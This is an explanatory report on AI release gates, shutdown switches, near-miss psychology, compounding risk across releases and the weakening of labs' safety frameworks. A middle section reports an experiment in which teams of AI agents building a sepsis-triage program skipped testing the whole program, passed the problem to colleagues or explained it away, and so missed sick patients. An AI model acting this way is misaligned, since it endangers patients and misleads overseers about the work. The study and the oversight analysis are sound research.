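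Barkett and colleagues recommend a form of staged release in which the lab must produce positive evidence of safety before each step, and the people with authority to halt do not answer to the people who want to ship. They warn against a version in which the lab advances by default and anyone who wants to halt must show that something has failed, as Thiokol's engineers had to. Their recommendation seems sound even if the prediction about labs is wrong, because it corrects a fault that both shuttle investigations documented. It may be hard to satisfy, since there is no agreed way to show that a highly capable model is safe, and a lab under pressure could come to accept weaker evidence at each stage, much as NASA did. The recommendation also includes enforceable criteria for rolling back a release, which a lab can act on only if it can cut off existing users.

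## Experiments on near misses, gradual change and shared responsibility

Accident investigators start from a disaster, so they can rarely say how often the same habits end harmlessly. Experimenters can give two groups the same facts except for one detail and compare their decisions. Researchers have done this for three possible parts of drift: false reassurance after a near miss, acceptance of gradual change, and loss of responsibility in a team. The experiments below are evidence about how well the people or AI agents who operate a release gate are likely to judge. None of them compared release gates with a shutdown switch or gave anyone the means to stop something already running.

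### Lucky escapes

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by chance, didn't. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to success, a near miss or failure. Ratings after a near miss were similar to ratings after a success, and significantly different from ratings after a failure. An organisation that judges its staff this way treats near misses as successes, so it has little reason to investigate them.

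Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. In one experiment, two groups saw the same data on past failures, but only one also read a paragraph about near misses. In a computer task, students chose the daily operations of a wheeled vehicle. They could consult estimates of wheel damage and received payoffs for the results. People who knew about near misses chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A committee could therefore estimate a risk correctly and still worry too little about it.

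Some reassurance after a use without failure is reasonable. Suppose a reviewer thinks it equally likely that a system fails on 1 per cent of uses or on 20 per cent, which makes the average risk 10.5 per cent. After one use without failure, the estimate should fall only slightly, to about 9.5 per cent, and even that assumes the reviewer learned only that nothing failed. A scorched O-ring on a shuttle that landed safely should have raised the estimate. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether participants were simply updating their risk estimates after a success, and concluded that mainly their feeling of risk had fallen.

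The same researchers found a similar effect with hurricanes. According to ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011), they asked about 100 MBA students and "risk-interested participants" whether they would buy flood insurance for a new home in a hurricane-prone area. One group heard nothing about near misses, another heard of one the year before, and another heard of near misses in each of the past three seasons. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, argue that hearing about near misses can lower people's sense of risk when it shouldn't. Newswise reports that in their studies both professional risk experts and the general public did less to protect themselves.

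However, near misses don't always make people careless. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) distinguishes resilient near misses, which people see as disasters that did not occur, from vulnerable ones, which they see as disasters that almost happened. People who saw a near miss as resilient underestimated the danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as vulnerable took more precautions. The pattern held for evacuating a house, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, among people with different amounts of expertise.

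The same near miss can be described as a success or as a near failure. After the B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, an official could truthfully have reported that the bomb's safety mechanisms had prevented an explosion, or that all but one of them had failed. A lab faces the same choice when it reports an attack that got past two filters before a third stopped it.

In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) found that people who heard about a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than people who heard nothing or heard about a near miss with obvious bad consequences. General appetite for risk was the same in every group, but the harmless near miss made people more optimistic, which helped to explain why they took fewer precautions. This suggests that replacing bold reviewers with cautious ones would not solve the problem, since both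 may become more optimistic after a month without harm.

Evidence from real storms is more mixed. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, describes research by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter on Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina in 1996 after people there had evacuated. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation only slightly influenced people's decisions. de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, surveyed 871 Florida residents by telephone over five days in 2019 while the storm threatened the state, and reached 255 of them again months after it had passed without making landfall there. These respondents reported less worry about flooding the second time. But worry would probably fall after any storm had gone, and less worry doesn't prove that people will prepare less for the next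 one.

Dillon and Tinsley worked on all the near-miss experiments described here, so replication by an unconnected team would be valuable. A related experiment, published in 2010, suggested that chance outcomes affect people's judgements of how ethical a decision was, especially when they can identify the victim. Li, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, repeated it with a main analysis specified in advance and did not find the effect. They tested ethical ratings, not near misses, so their result doesn't overturn the work on hurricanes. It is still a reason for caution about the study of NASA managers, which also depends on luck affecting a judgement.

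### Small steps and one large step

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports the experiment that most resembles a series of release decisions, though one of its two authors no longer stands by it. The 76 participants, mostly students, looked at photographs of a jar of pennies and approved or rejected another person's estimate of the money inside. To approve an estimate, they signed a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10 per cent. They earned 4 per cent of each estimate they approved. The computer checked 10 per cent of the time and charged them $5 if they had approved an estimate outside the limit. Approving a $14 estimate for a jar that held $10 therefore gained them 6 cents on average, because they earned 56 cents against an average penalty of 50 cents.

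The jar always held about $10. Half the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to $14. The other half saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round, passed the 10 per cent limit in the fourth round and reached $14 in the eleventh. Both halves then judged identical estimates for six rounds. Participants who had seen the gradual rise approved 52 per cent of them, while those who had seen the jump approved 24 per cent. In the eleventh round alone, the approval rates were 26 and 3 per cent.

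In a second study, with 74 people, the approval rate over two rounds was 43 per cent after the gradual rise and 12 per cent after the jump. Participants then estimated the money in the jar themselves and were paid for accuracy. Their estimates averaged $11.14 after the gradual rise and $10.23 after the jump, which suggested that the small steps had distorted their judgement of the amount as well as their willingness to approve.

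These effects are large, but the evidence for them is unreliable. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors describe who handled the data behind their joint papers, Max Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that a direct replication of a representative study had not confirmed the original results. He no longer stands by the paper's claims. According to the entry, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data and can't reproduce the published results. One published statistic also looks wrong, because it gives 200 judgements for the second study's two rounds, where 74 people would have made 148. This may be only a slip.

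The failed replication counts against the effect in this task, so the penny-jar experiment can no longer serve as laboratory evidence that people accept many small steps when they would reject one large step. Reviewers may still miss gradual change in other settings, and NASA did accept damage to the shuttle's O-rings that it had once ruled out. The case for comparing each release with the original standard, as well as with the previous release, therefore has to rest on accident records and arithmetic.

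Researchers who ran a separate experiment on people's own cheating, quoted by Big Think, found that 50 per cent of subjects cheated for 25 cents a problem in the first round, and 60 per cent for $2.50 a problem in the last. In a comparison group that could not cheat in the first two rounds, only about 30 per cent cheated in the last. But this group had neither a gradual rise in the reward nor earlier cheating to repeat, so the result may reflect habit as much as gradual change.

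The usual explanation is moral disengagement, in which people excuse a small wrong and then find a slightly larger one easier to excuse. UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School quotes typical excuses such as "No one got hurt". *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) lists gradual change among the conditions that earlier research linked to this process, along with a sense of injustice and self-serving rewards. This explanation fits a committee that knows it is bending its own rules better than one that honestly believes each step is safe. NASA's engineers mostly believed each step was safe, so an appeal to their honesty would not have helped them see the danger.

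### When everyone checks a part and nobody checks the whole

People who share a task may each leave the unpleasant or unassigned part to others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and it can make a large review weaker than a small one. Suppose a sole reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of testing the complete system, while nine reviewers each have only a 10 per cent chance because each assumes that a colleague will do it. If the nine decide independently, the chance that at least one of them tests it is about 61 per cent. Each would need a chance of about 23 per cent for the group to match the sole reviewer.

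Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied the problem in teams of AI agents. They gave the same programming job either to one agent or to a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager divided the job into eight parts and assigned them. In the basic arrangement, the coders could not message one another. No agent on the team had hostile instructions.

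The agents' task was to write a program that would decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their safety goal was to catch at least 95 per cent of cases, and their business goal was to keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so the budget covered treatment for at most 14 of the 100 test patients. Since 28 of the 100 had sepsis, no program could meet both goals, and the agents had to choose between them.

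The researchers ran most combinations of model and arrangement about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, teams caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for the two less capable models.

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the transcripts. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and to discover that it would miss sick patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some agents passed the problem to a colleague or explained it away. The researchers then calculated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the basic team remained after accounting for whether agents tested the program, discovered the problem and tried to fix it.

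| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the basic team | Advantage left after allowing for testing, discovery and repair |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) | 3.2 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
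| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing the work. The document hardly changed how often agents tested anything, but it seems to have made their individual choices more cautious. Using the lead alone gave uneven results on two models, while using the lead and document together worked well on all five.

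Ordinary review did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each coder a reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everything, each with and without instructions to look for safety problems. They also tried telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the whole system, and requiring coders to report concerns to the manager. None of these closed the gap. An extra approval for each part is a poor substitute for someone who tests the assembled result and can repair it.

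The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. Runs in which an agent tested the program may also have differed from the others in other ways. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, the teams again did worse, but the gaps were only 3 to 17 points. Failures to test and repair consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, the clearest gap appeared with Opus 4.1, an older model, and an independent ethics lead more than closed it.

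These results matter for any lab that divides its release checks among AI agents. One agent might test a new model's hacking ability, another its knowledge of biology and a third its filters. All three could do their jobs correctly without any of them testing the model with its tools connected and its filters under attack. If the agents all ran on the same underlying model, they might also share blind spots, making a common-cause failure more likely. Good behaviour by a single agent is weak evidence that a team will be safe, and a team's success on one job is little better. Mythos Preview, for example, had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest on the recommender.

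### From paid volunteers to a release committee

Unlike most of these participants, members of a release committee may spend weeks on a decision and can ask for more tests. They also have more reason to think hard than someone choosing imaginary flood insurance, because a mistake could harm people and end careers. But the pressure to approve is also much greater than that created by an incentive of 56 cents a signature. Higher stakes may not make the effects smaller, since shuttle managers misread their own near misses even though they had expertise and time, and lives were at stake.

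Some kinds of professional experience may help people see near misses as warnings. According to an article from AIHA, an association of workplace health and safety professionals, most people find near misses reassuring, and safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely seeing them as warnings. Yet the NASA staff in the 2008 study rated lucky managers much as students did. The difference may be whether a person's job includes looking for near misses. Design World reports that a researcher named Madsen found NASA catalogued near misses better, and used them more to improve its operations, when its leaders stressed both safety and the significance of projects. NASA was recording few near misses when Columbia launched.

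Hired participants also had no professional standard for when to refuse. A committee can set one by writing down, before it sees any results, which findings would stop a release. The danger is probably smaller than the experiments suggest for a committee that follows such a rule, but it may be about as large as they suggest for one that decides each case on general impression.

Most of the human experiments tested people deciding alone. Dillon asks which view would prevail in a group if some members had seen a near miss as proof of resilience and others as proof of vulnerability, and says that researchers have yet to establish the answer. Until they do, a committee could sensibly have each member write an account of an incident before discussing it, so that the committee at least considers any alarming interpretation.

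The AI-team results apply most directly to AI reviewers, although the agents were building a product, not deciding whether to release one. For human committees the results are mainly an analogy, but they are consistent with the Columbia Board's complaint that having everyone sign off on a launch made no one accountable for it.

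## Models of many gates and one switch

Experiments can show how a single reviewer is likely to err. Simple probability calculations can largely show how the errors of several reviewers combine. The rates in the models below are illustrative, not measured at any lab, so the results to take seriously are those that would hold at different rates.

### Four gates with a shared weakness

Suppose a lab puts each new model through four capability gates, and each gate misses a dangerous model one time in five. If the misses are independent, so that a miss at one gate doesn't change the chance of a miss at another, the chance that all four miss is 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. Each further gate divides that chance by five, so a large enough group of mediocre reviewers could be highly reliable. The political scientist Martin Landau applied this property to government agencies in 1969. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense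 acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) quotes him as writing that it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability".

Suppose that a tenth of each gate's misses come from a cause that all four share, such as a set of tests that can't detect some ability. This shared cause makes all four gates miss 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02, of dangerous models. Each gate also misses 0.18 of dangerous models for independent reasons, and the probability that all four do so at once is 0.18⁴, or about 0.001. The total is about 0.021, about 13 times the figure for fully independent gates. Adding gates reduces only the 0.001, so a hundred gates would still miss 0.02. Engineers call this the beta-factor model of common-cause failure, where beta is the shared fraction, here a tenth.

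Nuclear power stations rely on spare pumps and generators in the same way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says operating experience has shown that failures in such systems cannot be assumed to be independent. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) adds that the shared cause may be organisational, such as poor maintenance, even if the machines have different parts. Plant owners have often responded to a failure by testing the remaining machines and reporting that they worked. The NRC does not accept this as a reason to lower its estimate of the common-cause risk, though it concedes that its method can overestimate as well as underestimate that risk. Similarly, if a lab learns that one of its four gates missed a dangerous ability, showing that the other three work as designed gives little reassurance if the same team designed them all.

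Estimates of how far AI safeguards share the same weaknesses rest mostly on judgement so far. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven methods for making models safe with seven conditions that could defeat them. They note that if ten methods each fail one time in ten, all ten would fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, and one time in ten if they always failed together. They then considered three methods that labs can add cheaply to existing training: learning from human ratings, learning from another AI's ratings, and having a weaker system train a stronger one. They judged that every condition that could defeat the first could also defeat the other two.

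Dung and Mai's analysis, which they call highly exploratory, covers training methods, not release gates. But gates are likely to have a similar problem, because the easiest fifth gate to add is usually a variant of the fourth. Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often favour a method that fails in different conditions from the others, even over one that fails less often.

### What a switch adds

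Suppose the lab also has a shutdown switch that fails one time in ten, either because nobody gives the order or because the order doesn't work. Its value depends on what triggers it. If the trigger is outside reports of harm, the switch's failures may be independent of the gates' misses. But if the people who approved the model also judge the alarms, the switch may go unused when the shared weakness is the problem.

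| Safeguards | Dangerous models that get past all of them, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Four independent gates | 16 |
| Four gates that share a tenth of their misses | 210 |
| The same four, plus a fifth of the same kind | 202 |
| The same four, plus a switch that depends on the same judgement | 201 |
| The same four, plus an independent switch | 21 |

The switch that depends on the same judgement as the gates helps about as much as a fifth gate of the same kind, which is very little. The independent switch removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures. Even an independent switch that failed half the time would leave only 105 dangerous models, while adding any number of gates with the shared weakness would still leave at least 200.

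However, a fifth gate would also leave 21 if outsiders ran it with entirely different tests and a miss rate of one in ten. Unlike the switch, it would prevent the harm from starting. The advantage of a switch is that its operators can see what the model has done since release, which no reviewer could have seen beforehand. This helps only if they can act on what they see without persuading the release committee that its decision was wrong.

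### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

Gates also stop safe models. If each of the four gates wrongly refuses a safe model one time in ten, and all four must approve, the lab will refuse 34 per cent of its safe models (1 − 0.9⁴). Landau considered only one kind of failure. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, Heimann (1993) extended Landau's argument to both wrong approvals and wrong refusals, and applied the result to NASA.

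The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out how an organisation's structure affects the two kinds of error. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) contrasted hierarchies, in which a project needs approval at every level, with "polyarchies", in which any one unit can approve it. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988) added committees, which approve a project once enough members agree. The table applies these rules to reviewers with the error rates above, assuming that they err independently.

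| Approval rule | Dangerous models approved | Safe models refused |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 10% |
| All four must approve | 0.16% | 34% |
| Three of four must approve | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Any one of four can approve | 59% | 0.01% |

Requiring three approvals out of four lets through fewer dangerous models than a single reviewer does, and it also blocks fewer safe ones. If one model in ten is dangerous, requiring all four approvals is better still only when approving a dangerous model is at least 100 times as bad as refusing a safe one. That seems likely for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but unlikely for one whose main risk is slightly more effective spam.

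A lab that refuses a third of its safe models will lose business to labs that don't, so its managers will want to loosen the gates. Suppose they loosen all four equally until the lab refuses only 10 per cent of safe models overall. An outsider who only counted the gates would see no change. But if the test scores of safe and dangerous models follow two bell curves of equal width, each gate will miss about 43 per cent of dangerous models, and all four together will miss 3.4 per cent. This is still about six times better than one gate at its original setting, but 21 times worse than all four before they were loosened.

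In principle, a lab could escape the trade-off by hiring more reviewers. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) observes that enough decision makers, correctly arranged, could decide perfectly if each did better than chance, but identifies cost as the obstacle. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, notes that a similar theorem about machines requires infinitely many components, and therefore infinite money. Even that would not help if the reviewers shared a weakness, unless the lab spent some of the money on a different kind of test.

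### Safeguards that weaken one another

An added safeguard can also change how people behave. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, experts urged Congress to post more guards at American nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan, who had studied close calls with nuclear weapons, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the facilities less secure.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan used a computer to simulate Sagan's three reasons why adding guards can reduce security. First, a new guard may be working for the attackers. Similarly, an extra aircraft engine makes it less likely that all the engines stop but more likely that one catches fire. Second, guards may shirk because they expect their colleagues to act, as some of the AI agents in the sepsis experiment seemed to. Third, an organisation may overcompensate by taking more risks because it feels protected.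 In the simulation, infiltration made security rise and then fall before it reached its target. Shirking wasted guards and made infiltration more damaging. Overcompensation caused no reversal by itself but left the facility more vulnerable to infiltrators.

Whether extra guards backfire depends heavily on how the model treats shirking. Bunn (2004) replied to Sagan in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* by slightly changing this part of Sagan's model. In Sagan's version, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each new guard takes 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness. The force as a whole peaks at 84 per cent with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each new guard, so the force peaks at about 92 per cent with five guards and then declines slowly. Bunn found this more plausible, since many facilities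 employ large guard forces, but acknowledged that no public data could settle the matter.

Even Bunn's gentler version would greatly weaken a series of release gates. Suppose a lone gate catches 80 per cent of dangerous models, and each new gate multiplies every gate's catch rate by 0.85 because reviewers rely on one another. Four gates will then miss 6.7 per cent of dangerous models, compared with 0.16 per cent if each gate still caught 80 per cent independently. A fifth gate brings no improvement, and a sixth raises the share missed to 7.2 per cent.

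Overcompensation could also cancel the benefit of a switch. With the independent switch in the earlier table, a lab would have to submit ten times as many dangerous models to its gates before the benefit disappeared. With the switch that depends on the same judgement as the gates, an increase of 5 per cent would be enough. A lab should therefore worry less about having a switch than about having one that reassures its staff but isn't independent.

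Bunn proposed getting better data by staging mock attacks and varying the number of guards. A lab could similarly send 200 test models with planted dangerous abilities through its four gates. If each gate independently missed a fifth of them, probably at most one model would get past all four. If a tenth of each gate's misses had a cause shared by all four gates, about four models would. The test would replace illustrative miss rates with measured ones, but only for the kinds of danger the lab had thought to plant.

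### Ten per cent more risk at each release

Risk can also build up when every gate works as intended. Suppose a lab compares each release only with the one before, and allows it to carry up to 10 per cent more risk. If every release adds the full 10 per cent, risk will be about 2.6 times the original after 10 releases (1.1¹⁰) and 9.8 times after 24. This can happen without anyone misjudging the risk, so the result doesn't depend on the disputed psychological evidence that people fail to notice gradual change.

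A fixed limit stops the growth. If no release may carry more than 1.5 times the original risk, the lab can take four steps that each raise the risk by 10 per cent, bringing it to 1.46 times the original, but must refuse the fifth.

Large changes are also much easier to detect than small ones. Suppose the original model does something dangerous in 1 test run out of 1,000, and its successor in 1.1 out of 1,000. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the lab would need about 1.6 million runs of each model. After 24 increases of 10 per cent, the rate is 9.8 in 1,000, and about 1,100 runs each of the latest model and the original would be enough. A lab that tests each release only against the previous one will therefore usually find no significant difference at each step.

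Medical regulators call this problem "bio-creep". A drug company may win approval by showing that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one, and the next company may compare its drug with that slightly worse one. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for diagnostic software whose makers keep updating it. They judged each version on sensitivity, the share of sick people it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. An update was acceptable if it improved one measure and worsened the other by no more than five percentage points.

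In one simulation, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25. The measure that fell alternated, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points. Comparing each update with the latest approved version did not stop the decline, and the software ended up significantly worse on both measures.

But comparing every update with the original version can fail too. In another simulation, the software improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. By then the original was so easy to beat that the policy performed about as badly as approving every update. Policies that compared each candidate with all previously approved versions gave Feng and colleagues better control and still approved most of the useful updates.

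An AI lab could combine the two ideas. Suppose the lab limits each release to 1.5 times the original risk, and a better filter then halves the risk. Later releases could triple the risk from there without breaking the limit. A second rule, that no release may be materially riskier than the safest one before it, would preserve the improvement. The lab might sometimes have good reason to break the second rule, for example because a more capable model would be much more useful to doctors, but it would have to do so openly.

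These calculations assume that the lab can quantify risk. Labs can count how often a model gives a forbidden answer, but the risk also depends on who uses the model and for what. Feng and colleagues similarly focused on an unchanging patient population, and warned that controlling errors becomes extremely difficult if the relative performance of different versions keeps changing.

### What 300 uses without an incident prove

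A lab may treat a period without incidents after one release as evidence that the next step is safe. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the incident rate could still be after such a period. If each use has a chance *p* of causing an incident, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after 300 uses without an incident, the lab can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 1 per cent. At a million uses a day, a 1 per cent rate would mean 10,000 incidents daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the lab would need about three million uses without an incident.

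For the same reason, NASA's 87 shuttle missions without a loss between the Challenger and Columbia accidents were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. That record was compatible with a risk of losing about one flight in 30.

Even these weak conclusions need three assumptions. First, the uses must be independent. The lab may learn little more from 300 requests by one customer's program doing the same job than from one request. Second, the lab must notice every incident. If it notices only half, the upper limit doubles to about 2 per cent. Third, the model must stay the same. If the lab updates it after 200 uses, only the last 100 are direct evidence about the new version, and the limit rises to 3 per cent.

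When the new version is nearly identical to the old one, earlier uses should often still count as evidence that it is safe. But that argument depends on the similarity of the two versions, which the lab has to establish by testing. The argument is weakest when the update adds something the old version never had, such as the ability to run code.

### Two days of harm and a weekly review

Suppose that a release committee meets once a week, and that a released model starts to cause harm at a random moment. The harm accumulates evenly over two days and then ends. In five cases out of seven, it ends before the committee next meets. On average, the committee prevents one-seventh of the harm, even if it recognises the problem and stops it as soon as it meets.

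A daily meeting raises the figure to 75 per cent, and a person on duty who acts within six hours of the start prevents 88 per cent. Speed matters even more when harm accelerates. If the rate of damage doubles every six hours over the two days, the weekly committee prevents about 24 per cent and the person on duty prevents more than 99 per cent.

If the damage spreads evenly over 60 days, as it might with a gradual rise in fraud, the weekly committee prevents about 94 per cent of it, so a lab would gain little from having someone ready to act at night. All of these figures assume that the committee can cut off people who already have access as well as refuse the next release.

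### When small steps are a good method

The best-known defence of stepwise choice is *The science of "muddling" through* by the political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959). Lindblom imagined an official in charge of policy on inflation. Nobody in that position has the time or knowledge to list every relevant value, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, and rate every possible policy against the whole list. Instead, officials usually consider only policies that differ a little from the current one (Texas Politics, *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation*). Lindblom thought this was often the better method, because a small mistake does limited damage, and the official can learn from it and correct it with the next step.

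A lab is in a similar position to the official, since nobody can list everything that people might do with a general-purpose model. But Lindblom's argument works only if errors are visible, bounded and reversible. Interest rate changes usually meet these conditions, because officials can see the next month's inflation figures, a small change seldom ruins an economy overnight, and a rate raised last month can be lowered. A model release may not meet them. The lab may not see what a customer does with the model's answers, and a small change in access, such as giving the model a web browser, may greatly increase the damage the model can do. Releases can also be irreversible, as OpenAI could not recall GPT-2 once people had downloaded it.

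Decisions also tend to become harder to reverse over time. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the dilemma that a technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are hard to foresee, but hard to change once its effects are clear, because by then too many people depend on it. He advised decision makers to prefer choices whose errors they could discover quickly and correct easily. For a lab, that favours a hosted release over published weights. It also favours stopping to look for errors before hospitals and banks have built the model into their systems, because a release may become much harder to reverse within months.

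Economists have a related argument for delay, called the option value of waiting. If a decision is irreversible and better information is coming, keeping the choice open has value. Suppose a model brings society 10 units of benefit if it is safe and 30 units of harm if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is one in five. Releasing it now has an expected value of 2 (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30). Suppose a few months of testing would show for certain whether it is dangerous, but the delay would reduce the benefit of a safe model by one unit. Waiting then has an expected value of 7.2 (0.8 × 9), because the lab releases the model only if it is safe.

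If a switch let the lab release the model immediately and shut it down soon enough to limit the damage to 3 units, the expected value would be 7.4, slightly better than waiting. A switch therefore makes earlier release more attractive, which helps if the switch works but leads to overcompensation if it doesn't.

Staged release is a compromise between releasing now and waiting. Suppose the lab offers the model to 1 per cent of users during the months it would otherwise wait, and would suffer 1 per cent of the damage if the model were dangerous. The plan's value depends on whether the danger shows up in that small group.

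| Plan | Expected value if the trial reveals the danger | Expected value if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release without a switch | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| Staged release with a switch that limits damage to 3 units | 7.1 | 6.6 |

The switch adds almost nothing when the trial works. If the trial fails, staging alone is worse than an immediate release because the lab has delayed the release without learning anything, but the switch recovers most of the loss. The size of the recovery depends on the generous assumption that a shutdown prevents nine-tenths of the damage. If it prevented only half, the 6.6 would fall to 4.2, and if the harm was complete before anyone noticed, the switch would be worth nothing.

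## Written commitments: how labs' conditions for release have changed

A limit can stop risk from building up over many releases only if the limit stays fixed. Frontier labs publish their limits in safety frameworks, which they have revised so often that researchers can now compare the versions commitment by commitment.

### From a test result to a delayed release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares 12 developers' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and quotes the rules from the second version of OpenAI's. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could give. It reaches Critical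 if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process itself once connected to laboratory equipment.

Testers might find that people with a basic education in biology get much further towards growing a known pathogen with a new model than without it. If OpenAI concludes that the model has reached High, it must withhold the model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and must protect the weights while development continues. If the model has reached Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI must therefore act on the test result, but OpenAI itself judges whether the help was "meaningful" and whether the safeguards are sufficient.

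Most frameworks also had conditions for halting when METR compared them in December 2025.

| What the developer set conditions for halting | Developers |
|---|---|
| Both release and development | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, G42 |
| Release only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Development only | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Neither | Cohere |

METR's categories cover plans to release or develop a model, so they don't show which labs would switch off a model that people already use. Six of the 12 developers have also revised their frameworks since METR's comparison.

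Even where a condition exists, its wording often leaves the lab a choice. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and didn't make clear who would make the final decision. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. A lab may behave better or worse than its document, but outsiders have little other evidence of when it would halt.

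Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened between versions without clear justification. They warned that, without a list of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab is adapting or lowering its standards.

### 710 commitments in twelve revisions

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, set out to measure what that warning described. Zhu collected the public versions of all 12 developers' frameworks and traced 12 revisions by the seven developers that had made any. Zhu divided each earlier version into commitments, meaning statements that commit a lab to a practice with any force from "must" to "may". Zhu then looked for each commitment's counterpart in the later version and for new commitments, which produced 710 entries.

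A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how strongly it bound the lab, what the lab would disclose, or what followed from a result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" was material, but renumbering a section was not.

Zhu then asked what someone would learn from reading only the lab's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. Meta disclosed in its changelog that its measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to every 12, but in its changelog it mentioned only "adjusting the update cadence". OpenAI listed 12 items in its changelog but did not mention that its promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing had become a discretionary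 clause.

Eight of the 12 revisions came with an account of what had changed. Those eight contained 392 material changes. The labs failed to identify 64 per cent of them under a strict standard, which counts a vague mention like Microsoft's as an omission, and 30 per cent under a lenient standard, which doesn't. The table shows the results by lab, calculated from Zhu's counts.

| Developer | Revisions traced | Material changes | Silent, strict standard | Silent, lenient standard | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them |
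|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 165 | 62% | 24% | 88% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 59 | 63% | 27% | 59% |
| Meta | 1 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver | 1 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI | 4 | 88 | No account published | No account published | 65% |

Across all seven developers, 75 per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, but the figure is still 70 per cent without these mixed cases.

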